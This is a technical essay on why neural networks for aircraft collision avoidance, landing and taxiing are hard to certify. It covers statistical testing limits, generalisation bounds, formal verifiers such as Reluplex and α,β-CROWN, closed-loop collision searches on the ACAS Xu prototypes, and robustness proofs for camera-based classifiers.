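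Simulation might make billions of hours of testing practical for a small network, because it can run much faster than real time. At one decision per second, 3 billion hours contain about 11 trillion decisions. If each takes 13,000 multiplications, a processor that performs 10 billion multiplications per second would finish in under six months. Butler and Finelli accept in principle that very fast tests of a slow system can establish very low failure rates, but they add that testers also have to determine whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than running the program.

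For collision avoidance, the simulator would also have to produce rare combinations of pilots, sensors and flight paths as often as they occur in real flight. An error in the simulator that affected one hour in 100 million would be ten times as common as the failures the test was meant to exclude. Actual simulations have been far smaller. Even if none of the 1.5 million encounters in the earlier ACAS Xu study had ended badly, the study would have supported only the claim that fewer than about two encounters in a million end badly.

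### What smooth behaviour would add

Engineers could learn much more from each test if they knew that a network's scores changed slowly as its inputs changed. Suppose they scale the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network to run from 0 to 1, and each test guarantees the decision whenever each input is within 0.05 of its tested value. They could then divide the space into boxes 0.1 wide and cover every encounter with 10⁵, or 100,000, tests. If the guaranteed distance were 0.005, they would need 10 billion. They would not have to know how often each encounter occurs. The guaranteed distance shrinks to zero near a decision boundary, so a strip along each boundary would remain uncovered, and the engineers would have to show that both advisories are acceptable there.

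Without a known limit on how sharply a network's output can change with its inputs, a test shows only what the network decides at the point tested. If a network with five inputs gives a wrong advisory in a region that spans 1% of each input's range, that region fills 0.01⁵ of the input space, or one part in 10 billion. A million random tests would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting it. Yet if real encounters were spread evenly over the same space, a system that decides once a second would enter the region about once every 2.8 million hours.

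Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers in other fields can gain confidence in a part by testing it under more stress than it will meet in service. This method depends on continuity and on knowing what counts as stress, and software usually meets neither condition. For a collision-avoidance network, nobody knows of a "heaviest" encounter that, if handled safely, would show that the network can handle all the lighter ones.

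### Bounds on errors with new data

Learning theory offers a different way to get from tested inputs to untested ones. A generalisation bound limits how much higher a network's error rate can be on new inputs than on the examples it has seen. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers for bounds of this kind. In a simple version, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

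error on new inputs ≤ error on the examples + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here n is the number of examples and N is the number of different networks that training could have produced. The bound includes N because training picks a network that does well on those particular examples, so the bound has to hold for every network it might have picked.

If each of the 13,000 weights and biases in an ACAS Xu prototype uses 32 bits, N is 2⁴¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ and ln N is about 288,000. With 2.7 million examples, the square root in the bound is 0.23. Even if the network chose the right advisory for every example, the bound would guarantee only that it is wrong on less than about 23% of new inputs.

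More refined bounds can be tighter, but some are misleading. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, a 2024 study by outside contractors that used ACAS Xu as one of its cases, warns that networks that look worse by some bounds based on the size of the weights tend to perform better on new data.

All these bounds assume that the examples are independent draws from the operating distribution. The ACAS Xu examples are points on a regular grid, so even the 23% figure does not strictly apply to flight. A bound on the average error rate also does not show where the errors are, and a few could be concentrated in the encounters that matter most.

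### From a safety target to an error rate

A network may not need a tiny error rate if the system around it tolerates mistakes. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) examines a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. Failure would have only minor effects because the pilots are also watching for the sign. Pai divides up the failure allowance for the whole system and derives a limit of two missed signs per 10,000 taxi operations.

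The network examines 12 successive images, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. It misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more. If the network misses the sign in an image with probability p, independently each time, the probability of missing it altogether is

P(miss) = Σ C(12, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 7 to 12

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 12 images. A p of 0.124 just meets the limit. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives about 0.5 missed signs per 10,000. A network that is wrong on one image in ten would thus be good enough.

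But the 12 images show the same sign in the same light, a fraction of a second apart. If fog or glare hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. In the worst case, the network misses either all 12 or none, and the system fails in 10% of operations, about 2,000 times as often as calculated. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but replies that the calculation serves only to set requirements, which developers must verify with realistic, correlated images.

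That answer works if the developers test the final requirement directly, not just the error rate per image. They would need about 15,000 independent taxi operations without a missed sign, by the same calculation used for flight hours. Such testing is feasible for a function whose failure would have minor effects, but not for one whose failure could cause a catastrophe.

Pai also estimates that measuring the error rate per image to within 0.012 requires 26,393 independent samples. The samples must come from a representative distribution, and that distribution must stay stable for as long as the claim is to hold. A new airport with unusual signs or lighting could break this assumption.

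### A statistical certificate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a certificate that needs no access to a network's weights. An authority first sets a tolerable failure probability and the range of disturbances the network must withstand. The developer then randomly disturbs an input many times, each time recording the highest score that any wrong answer receives. The method fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to these scores and calculates how often one would be high enough to cause a wrong decision. It repeats this for many inputs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

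The proposal would at least make authorities state publicly what failure rate they accept. Levy and Perl report that on ACAS Xu networks, where the true probabilities can be calculated exactly, the estimates were off by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. But if 1% means one percentage point, the error could be up to 10 million times the target of 10⁻⁹ they use for a car's emergency braking system.

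Estimates at that level depend on the assumption that the scores follow a bell curve. An event with a probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the mean, while a thousand samples rarely reach much beyond three. A statistical test can check whether the curve fits the scores in the sample, but not whether it fits the far tail. Levy and Perl admit that sampling can miss a narrow region of failures and "falsely" certify an unsafe system.

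The margin for sampling error is also a problem because it is calculated with Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution but is very cautious. To bring the margin down to 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence, a developer would need about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ inputs. Showing that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ with the same confidence would take 4.6 billion inputs if none of them caused a failure. A target set per hour must also be converted to a rate per image. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so one failure per billion hours means one per 36 trillion images if every wrong decision counts as a failure.

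The certificate assumes that the random disturbances represent what the system will meet in operation. If the weather or the sensors change beyond the stated range, the certificate no longer applies. When the scores do not follow a bell curve, Levy and Perl suggest either narrowing the range or counting the failures exactly. Exact counting removes the risk that a sample misses a bad region, but the program they cite timed out after 24 hours on networks only slightly larger than the ACAS Xu prototypes.

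## What mathematical proof has shown about collision-avoidance networks

A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a statement is true for every input in a stated range, not just the inputs a tester chooses. Unless it runs out of time, it either proves the statement or finds a counterexample, an input for which the statement is false. Researchers have run verifiers on the ACAS Xu prototypes since 2017. They proved many statements about single advisories, but found collisions when they followed the aircraft through whole encounters.

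### How a program can cover infinitely many inputs

A verifier checks a property by searching for a violation. To prove that a network never advises "clear of conflict" in some range of encounters, it searches that range for an input that gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score. If it can show that no such input exists, the property holds.

The verifier first writes this question as equations and inequalities. The network's weighted sums become equations, the range of encounters limits the inputs, and the negated property limits the scores. Without the ReLU nodes, this would be a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even with thousands of variables. But each ReLU node adds a choice between two equations, because its output is either its weighted sum or zero.

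A network with one input and two ReLU nodes shows how a verifier can avoid trying every combination:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The output y is the absolute value of x. Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and the property is that y never exceeds 1.5. Neither node can output more than 1, so adding their ranges gives y ≤ 2, which is not enough to prove the property.

The verifier can get a better limit by relaxing the ReLU steps, which means replacing each one with straight lines that enclose its graph. For a total z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. Therefore

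y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

and the property holds for every x in the range. The relaxed problem allows some outputs that the network cannot produce, such as y = 1 at x = 0. But it also includes every output that the network can produce, so the proof is valid for the network.

The verifier can also split the problem into cases. If x is at least 0, the second node outputs zero and y = x. If x is at most 0, the first node outputs zero and y = −x. In both cases, y is at most 1. In a deep network, the relaxation becomes looser with each layer, so verifiers usually combine the two methods. They relax the whole problem, split on one node if the result is inconclusive, and relax each half again with tighter limits.

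### Reluplex, step by step

Before 2017, specialised verifiers could handle only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex to check the ACAS Xu prototypes, which have 300 nodes each. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs. The simplex method starts with values that violate some of the constraints and fixes them one at a time. Reluplex stores each ReLU node as two variables, the total of its inputs and its output, and temporarily allows an output that doesn't match the ReLU function of the total.

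For the same small network, the question is whether y can be between 0.5 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1. The nodes' totals are t₁ and t₂, and their outputs are o₁ and o₂. The equations are t₁ = x, t₂ = −x and y = o₁ + o₂, and every variable starts at 0.

| What is wrong | Repair |
|---|---|
| y is 0, below its lower limit of 0.5 | Set y to 0.5 |
| y no longer equals o₁ + o₂ | Set o₁ to 0.5 |
| o₁ is 0.5, but ReLU(t₁) is 0 | Set t₁ to 0.5 |
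| t₁ no longer equals x | Set x to 0.5 |
| t₂ no longer equals −x | Set t₂ to −0.5 |

Now o₂ = 0 is also correct, because ReLU(−0.5) is 0. Reluplex has found the answer x = 0.5 without splitting into cases.

Reluplex splits on a node only after repairing that node five times. After a split, it recalculates the limits on other variables, and these often show that further nodes must be on or must be off. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the nodes often settled the rest. When the limits in one case contradict each other, that case has no solution. If every case ends in a contradiction, there is no counterexample and the property holds.

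Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per question. Reluplex answered all eight, each in 93 seconds or less, while the best of the other solvers answered three.

They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network once, but finding one can be as hard as 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in computer science. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of yes-or-no values satisfies a whole list of conditions, each of the form "a or b or c". If 1 means yes and 0 means no, a single ReLU node can compute such a condition:

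1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

The result is 1 if at least one of the three values is 1, and 0 otherwise. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also be fast on every 3-SAT problem, and no known method is. This concerns the worst case, so it does not mean that the ACAS Xu networks are hard to verify, nor does it set a maximum size for networks that can be verified. But a developer can't count on a proof attempt finishing in time just because an earlier one did on a similar network.

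### Proofs about single advisories

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of the prototypes. Each time in the table is the total for the networks on which Reluplex reached an answer.

| | Property | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved on 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 |
| 2 | Same encounters: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved on 1, counterexamples on 35 | 23 |
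| 3 | Intruder close ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | Proved on 42 | 8 |
| 4 | Intruder close ahead, flying away more slowly than the ownship: not "clear of conflict" | Proved on 42 | 3 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved on 1 | 5 |
| 6 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | Proved on 1 | 50 |
| 7 | Vertical separation large: no strong turn | Timed out on 1 | – |
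| 8 | Vertical separation large, last advisory "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample on 1 | 11 |
| 9 | Intruder near, last advisory "weak right": "strong left" | Proved on 1 | 28 |
| 10 | Intruder far away, a different network: "clear of conflict" | Proved on 1 | 6 |

The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real fault, an input for which the network's output differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already shown signs of the discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to remove it. The 35 counterexamples to property 2 turned out to be acceptable behaviour, which meant the requirement was wrong. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even if the intruder is far away.

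Property 7 covers every distance, bearing, heading and speed in the operating range, and it was the only property for which Reluplex reached no answer. The properties it proved cover much smaller regions. Property 3 applies only when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost exactly ahead and almost exactly head-on, with both aircraft very fast. This region is about one part in 40 million of the input space. The aircraft are closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second from meeting, and no turn could help if they are at the same altitude. Property 5 covers distances of 250 to 400 feet at the same altitude, which already count as a near mid-air collision. These proofs rule out some absurd advisories, but they provide little evidence about whether the system would have kept the aircraft apart.

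Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness on one network, at five arbitrary points and for five values of δ, the largest change allowed in each input. At points 2, 3 and 5, the advisory stays the same for every δ up to 0.1. At points 1 and 4, it stays the same at 0.025 but can change at 0.05. If each input is scaled so that its full range equals 1, a δ of 0.025 allows the distance to change by about 1,500 feet and the bearing by 9 degrees at the same time. That tolerance is generous, but it was shown at only five points. Covering the whole input space with boxes of that size would take 3.2 million proofs for each network.

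Proofs also take much longer as the box grows. At point 5, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1. To prove global robustness, Reluplex has to compare two copies of the network over all inputs, which Katz and colleagues managed only for small networks.

### Thousands of unsafe advisories

The ten properties were based on intuition, but Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) derived theirs from the way aircraft move in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*. They used VerticalCAS, a simplified open-source system that advises climbs and descents. An advisory is "safeable" if the ownship can follow it for one second and still avoid the intruder afterwards by strengthening or reversing the manoeuvre. If an encounter starts in a state with a safeable advisory, and the network always chooses a safeable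 advisory when there is one, the ownship can still avoid the intruder after every second and the encounter cannot end in a collision. Checking single advisories is therefore enough to prove safety over time.

The regions in which an advisory is unsafe have curved edges, because an accelerating aircraft follows a parabola. Reluplex accepts only straight edges, so the researchers approximated the curves with straight lines that made the unsafe regions slightly too large. They then cut the regions into 42,032 pieces and checked each one. In 3,957 pieces, or 9.4%, Reluplex found an input for which the network gives an unsafe advisory even though a safe one exists.

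In 2,605 of these cases, the network advised "clear of conflict". Some are serious because the intruder is only seconds away and the pilot gets no instruction to avoid it. Other counterexamples come from a requirement that no trained network could meet. In some encounters, "climb" is the only safe advisory on one side of a point and "descend" is the only safe one on the other, so the network's decision boundary would have to pass through exactly that point. Julian and colleagues suggested checking only encounters where at least two advisories are safe, so that the network has some room to switch between them.

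Reluplex returns one counterexample per piece, whether the unsafe area is tiny or fills the piece, so the 9.4% figure is also not an error rate.

### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Julian and Kochenderfer call properties like those of Katz and colleagues "only sanity checks". A network may satisfy all ten and still steer its own aircraft into another. The outcome depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft responds to each, so a proof of safety has to cover this whole closed loop.

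Julian and Kochenderfer divided the possible encounters into small cells. They used a verifier to determine which advisories the network could give anywhere in each cell, then used the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could reach one second later. They repeated this second by second until the set of reachable cells stopped changing. If no cell in the final set contains a near mid-air collision, the system is safe, provided the equations describe the aircraft correctly. The method overestimates where the aircraft can go, so it can prove that a system is safe but cannot prove that one is unsafe.

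Proofs succeeded for both simplified systems, but only under narrow conditions. For VerticalCAS, the intruder had to fly level, and the ownship's vertical acceleration could differ from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared. When pilots could respond up to three seconds late, the proof failed because the network kept reversing its advice while the pilot was still following the old advice. Adding a rule that blocked a second reversal made the proof succeed again.

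HorizontalCAS, which advises turns, was proved to keep the aircraft at least 1,046 feet apart, assuming constant speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second and exact turn rates. The proof took 14.8 billion verifier queries and 227 hours of processor time. It failed when position errors of up to 5% were allowed, because in many cells the network could then advise either a strong left or a strong right turn and might alternate between them until the aircraft collided.

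The full ACAS Xu prototypes are harder to verify because speeds vary. *Verification of Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Lookup Tables* (2021) assessed them in the closed loop for selected scenarios. Bak and Tran then tried to cover the whole operating range.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran assumed conditions that favour the system: perfect sensors, an ownship that follows every advisory instantly and exactly, constant speed for both aircraft, and an intruder that flies in a straight line. Real flights are less orderly, so a proof of safety under these assumptions might not hold in practice, but any collision the search finds is stronger evidence against the system because bad sensors or slow pilots cannot have caused it.

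The search starts from near mid-air collisions and works back in time:

1. Divide all near mid-air collisions into small groups by position, speed, heading and last advisory. The first attempt used about 1.27 million groups.
2. For one group, calculate exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid, at first of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, and run the networks on the rounded values. Discard any state for which they would have given a different advisory.
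4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, the system cannot reach that group of collisions. If the aircraft are now more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, the search has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.

Rounding leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so the search can run the network on each one. This works for a network of any size or design, provided it has few input variables. But any collision path the search finds is for a system that rounds its inputs, and the prototypes do not. Bak and Tran therefore replayed each path with the original networks. If the collision disappeared, they halved the grid spacing and searched again. They proved that this process eventually either shows the rounded system to be safe or finds a collision in the original one.

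It usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute. In the most worrying case, the ownship was flying at 114 feet per second and already moving away from the path of an intruder, which was approaching from behind at 1,100 feet per second. The positions and speeds that Bak and Tran list imply that the aircraft would have passed about 4,250 feet apart if the ownship had flown straight. Instead, when they were about 54,500 feet apart, the system advised a weak right turn. It kept the ownship turning right for almost a minute, back into the intruder's path, and the aircraft came within 254 feet of each other.

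In another case, the intruder approached from ahead and to the left, and the system advised a right turn as soon as the intruder came within range. The two aircraft still came within 309 feet of each other. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range, so that a slow ownship could turn earlier. But under the same assumptions, a weak left turn held from the same moment would have kept the aircraft about 2,700 feet apart, so the turn's direction mattered as well as its timing.

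Both intruders were flying at about 750 miles per hour, close to the speed of sound at sea level. Such speeds are inside the operating range but unusual in civil traffic. In the collision described earlier, where the bearing input jumped from −π to π (from −180 to 180 degrees), the intruder flew at only 390 feet per second, or 266 miles per hour, so that case is harder to dismiss as unusual.

Bak and Tran obtained a proof for fast ownships. With the ownship's speed between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and a finer grid, the search checked 3.7 million groups in about 32 minutes and found no path to a collision. The result applies only to networks with rounded inputs, and its lowest speed, 682 miles per hour, is faster than airliners usually cruise. For ownships between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the search found a collision in the original system. The aircraft were 498.5 feet apart when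 vertical separation ran out, just under the 500-foot limit.

### What simulation found in the same system

Bak and Tran also simulated random encounters under the same assumptions, in 100 batches of 1.5 million. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, batches averaged 17.07 near mid-air collisions. When they started at different altitudes and lost vertical separation during the encounter, the average was 0.07, or about seven near mid-air collisions in 150 million runs.

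| | Simulation | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest intruder in a collision, same altitude | 928 ft/s | 390 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in a collision, same altitude | 452 ft/s | 882 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in a collision, altitudes converging | 343 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

So simulation would also have shown that the system is unsafe at equal altitudes, but it would have suggested that only slow ownships with very fast intruders were at risk. An engineer who excluded those speeds because of the 150 million simulations would have missed the collision with the slow intruder.

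The averages don't measure how often the system would fail in service, because Bak and Tran drew speeds and angles evenly from the whole operating range, while real traffic is concentrated in a small part of it. The backward search doesn't measure how often failures would occur either.

### Whether the network or the table is at fault

Bak and Tran did not search the original lookup table for collisions, although their title calls the "compression" unsafe, which implies that the table was safe and the networks introduced the danger. A fair comparison would use the table with the same starting positions and speeds and check whether the aircraft still collide. Their method should suit the table well, because the table already represents every situation as one of a finite number of grid points.

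The table probably allows some collisions too, since its optimisation may accept a small risk of collision to avoid many alerts. A closed-loop proof fails if any collision is possible, however unlikely. In the 2018 simulations, which included sensor noise, the table and the networks had almost the same rate of near mid-air collisions. The range limit of 60,760 feet also comes from the original system's design.

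Work on the simplified systems shows that a safety proof can fail because of the policy in the table. The HorizontalCAS networks chose the same advisory as their table in 97.9% of states, yet the proof failed once turn rates could vary slightly. Julian and Kochenderfer fixed this by lowering the penalty for alerts, recomputing the table's scores and training new networks on them. The new networks remained safe when turn rates varied by up to 0.2 degrees per second, but they alerted more often.

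Other failures seem to come from the network. In the counterexample to property 8, the network's output directly contradicts the table. The jump in the bearing input is also more likely to cause errors in a network, which has to learn from examples that −180 and 180 degrees are the same direction.

Researchers have also checked tables formally. Jeannin and others used the idea of a safeable advisory to analyse a table-based policy from the ACAS X family, and Julian and colleagues later adopted the idea. The collisions Bak and Tran found show that the prototypes are unsafe, but we can't tell whether replacing the table made them unsafe until someone runs the backward search on the ACAS Xu table itself.

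### Exact proofs and inexact arithmetic

A proof about a network usually treats its values as exact real numbers, but computers round them. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot store 100,000,001. Subtracting first, then adding 1, gives the correct answer, 1. Two programs that add the same weighted values in different orders can therefore produce slightly different scores. When two advisories are nearly tied, the difference may change the decision, so a property proved for the equations may not hold for the code on the aircraft.

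Verifiers also round numbers. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions would be at least ten times slower. After every 5,000 steps of a certain kind, it measures the accumulated error and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues say this increases confidence but "does not guarantee soundness", so Reluplex could in principle report a proof of something false. Bak and Tran avoid part of this problem because their search runs the network instead of reasoning about its equations. Their result applies to an aircraft only if the aircraft's computer rounds the same way.

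The problem has also affected the rules of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a tiny amount. Two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, because one tool had proved the exact property and another had found a counterexample to a slightly looser one (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it in one fixed software environment. If the output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample does not count against a tool that claims a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no such rule can settle the closest cases independently of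 the software.

Engineers can keep rounding from invalidating a proof by requiring a margin between scores. If a verifier shows that the score for "clear of conflict" is always at least 0.001 worse than the best score, and rounding can never change the difference between two scores by that much, the conclusion also holds for the deployed code. The verifier's own rounding errors also need a limit, and PyRAT, a tool from the French research organisation CEA, accounts for them when it runs on ordinary processors.

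### How large a network the tools can handle

Verifiers have improved much since Reluplex, which needed more than two hours per network for property 1. The 2026 competition included 186 questions about the ACAS Xu prototypes and allowed six hours for all of them, an average of less than two minutes each. Faster hardware accounts for some of the difference, but modern tools also run on graphics processors and work on many cases at once.

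*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven verification tools on 25 sets of questions. The next year's competition had 13 tools and 30 sets, with 553 networks and 3,618 questions. α,β-CROWN won both times. It bounds the ReLU steps with straight lines, adjusts the lines' slopes to get the tightest limits on the network's output, and splits the problem into cases when those limits are not tight enough.

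| Network in the 2025 and 2026 competitions | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu prototype | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Classifier for small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 |

VGG-16 has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu prototype, but verifiers check much narrower properties of it. Each property concerns small changes to one photograph, and some allow only a single pixel to change, whereas the ACAS Xu properties cover whole ranges of encounters. An ACAS Xu network also has only five inputs, so a verifier can divide the input region into smaller ones. Halving the range of every input gives 32 regions for an ACAS Xu network, but 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ for VGG-16.

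A network's design, as well as its size, affects how hard it is to verify. In *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018) found that networks with many narrow layers were generally easier to verify than networks with a few wide ones. They point out that dividing ACAS Xu into 45 networks also made the proofs easier.

Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are especially hard to verify because they contain more complicated steps than ReLU. The team that proposed the transformer questions for the competition therefore built unusually small models with two or three layers. These models classify only about 60% of unaltered photographs correctly, and the questions allow each pixel to change by only one of 255 brightness steps.

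The competition also shows how hard it is to check a verifier. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a correct one, but the organisers usually do not know the correct answer in advance. If a tool wrongly claims a proof, they can catch the error only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. Two of the benchmarks exist to test the verifiers themselves. In 2026, second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code. An authority that relied on such a tool would need an independent way to check its proofs. Katz and colleagues proposed in 2017 that verifiers produce proofs that a separate program can check.

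## Camera and driving networks, which have no complete specification

Verification requires a precise statement to check. For ACAS Xu, engineers can compare a network with the lookup table, and Christensen and colleagues aim for full agreement with it at every grid point. No such table exists for a network that detects runways, pedestrians or other aircraft in camera images.

People can say what such a network should do, for example report a runway whenever one is in view, but they cannot express it in terms of the pixel values that the network receives. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, describes the intended behavior as a function f that gives the correct answer for every image but is too complex to program directly. Developers know f only through pairs (x, f(x))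 of images and labels, and some of the labels are slightly wrong.

Developers therefore keep some labelled images out of training and count how many the network gets right. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) notes that assurance for a network often consists only of this test, although DO-178C states that testing alone cannot show the absence of errors. A good score also doesn't show that the images and labels captured what the developers wanted. Tambon and colleagues note that an algorithm can work as its developers trained it to but not as they intended.

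### Stability as a substitute for correctness

To say anything about images that nobody has labelled, researchers usually fall back on local robustness, which requires similar images to get the same answer. Getting from there to correctness takes four assumptions about a labelled image x₀ and a distance δ:

- The label of x₀ is correct.
- The network gives x₀ that label.
- The network gives the same answer for every image within δ of x₀.
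- Every image within δ of x₀ shows the same thing as x₀.

If all four hold, the network is right about every image within δ. A verifier can prove only that the answer stays the same across those images. To conclude that the network will be right in service, engineers must also assume that every camera image will lie within δ of one they have checked.

A stable answer can still be wrong, so researchers check only images that the network classifies correctly. The proofs then leave out every error that testing has already found.

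Nearby images can also show different things. Cima and colleagues use the example of detecting other aircraft, which look tiny at long range. If a camera spreads a 60-degree view over 1,000 pixels, an aircraft with a wingspan of 10 metres fits into one pixel at a distance of 10 kilometres. Two aircraft that far apart, each flying towards the other at 100 metres per second, would meet in 50 seconds. In haze, that pixel might differ from the surrounding sky by only 0.04 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The image is then within 0.05, in the maximum norm, of an image of empty sky. A proof that the network gives the same answer for every image within 0.05 of this one would therefore also prove that the network cannot detect the aircraft. This one pixel should change the answer, unlike the green pixel in the traffic-light example described earlier.

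Pixel distance also fails to cover ordinary changes in a scene. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) followed one pixel in a picture of a traffic sign as the camera turned by 10 degrees, and it went from black to white to grey. A tolerance large enough to include that change would let every pixel take almost any value, and no useful network could pass verification. Durand and colleagues place lens flare and snow even further from the original image than a change of viewpoint.

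They instead vary the camera's position and angle, not the pixels directly. They derive a formula for how each pixel changes as the camera moves or turns, enclose the result between straight lines, and pass those lines to a verifier. On images from the verification competition, this revealed weaknesses to camera motion in some networks, and a runway classifier had similar weaknesses. The method works for flat objects such as signs, road markings and runways, provided nothing blocks the camera's view of them. Rain and glare would each need a separate formula.

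Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the checked images cover what the camera will see. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents a public collection of runway images, finds that studies of vision-based landing typically use proprietary data or a single simulator. They rarely detail the data set's design or its operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which the system is meant to work.

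### A landing system whose best guess can switch

*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, Airbus, 2026) tests a landing system under camera roll and contrast changes. A network marks the four corners of the runway in the image, and a conventional geometric program calculates the aircraft's position from them. On unaltered images, the median position error was about 201 metres, compared with 70 metres when the program received the true corners.

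The network usually proposes several candidate runways, each with a confidence score, and the software keeps the one with the highest score. If a slight roll changes which candidate scores highest, the corners can jump to another part of the image, and the calculated position jumps with them. ACAS Xu has the same kind of jump when it switches between advisories, but the two advisories may be about equally good at that point, while two places in an image can't both be the right runway.

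Theau and Ducoffe searched for the worst combination of roll and contrast by dividing the possible combinations into boxes and discarding any box that could not contain it. They found position errors above 1,000 metres, their limit for a safe estimate. Such a search can get arbitrarily close to the worst case only if there is a limit on how fast the error changes. They therefore had to assume that the same candidate leads throughout, so their guarantee does not cover jumps between candidates. A common shortcut is an attack that follows the slope of the error, but it often did worse than trying rolls at random, so a system that survives it may still be fragile.

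### An Airbus classifier for taxiing

In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024), Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues applied a verifier to an Airbus prototype that could help pilots notice objects on the runway. The prototype is a network of about 8,000 ReLU nodes that sorts images into aircraft, vehicle, person or no object. The images come from video that Airbus recorded on 400 flights over two years. Each is shrunk to 32 by 32 grey pixels and shows one object in the centre. The network classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images (85.3%) correctly.

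The researchers then checked three kinds of change to the correctly classified images. Noise can change each pixel by a different amount, up to a limit. A brightness change adds the same amount to every pixel, and a contrast change multiplies every pixel's difference from an average grey by the same factor.

| Largest change allowed | Images | Proved stable | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
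| Noise of 0.05 | 1,097 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise of 0.1 | 1,097 | 14 | 829 | 254 |
| Brightness shift of 0.5 | 1,097 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Contrast changed by 10% | 1,145 | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast changed by 50% | 1,145 | 839 | 306 | 0 |

The first three rows leave out 48 images whose analysis did not finish within the limit of 80 hours per image. A noise limit of 0.05 is about 13 of the 255 steps in ordinary digital brightness. Under that limit, the study proved the network both correct and stable for 235 of all 1,342 test images, or 17.5%.

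Elboher and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that the network withstood changes in brightness and contrast better than noise, because outdoor light is hard to predict, while engineers can filter out some of the noise. But the comparison is uneven, because the verifier can vary only one number for brightness and 1,024 for noise. It searches for the worst combination of those 1,024, which a real sensor would almost never produce. Outdoor light also rarely brightens every pixel equally, because the sun casts shadows.

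Each counterexample is a genuine abrupt change in output if a person would still recognise the object. The study cannot show how often such changes would occur on a real runway. The proofs also do not cover the part of the system that must find the object and centre the image on it. Airbus does not plan to use these networks in its products as they are.

### Boeing's taxiing network and the aircraft's own shadow

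Shadows can affect Boeing's experimental TaxiNet, which steers an aircraft along a runway. A camera on the right wing films the runway, and a network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading angle. A hand-written controller turns these two numbers into a steering angle. The specification problem is smaller here because the correct answer for each image is a distance and an angle that a simulator can provide exactly. Boeing also required the whole system to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

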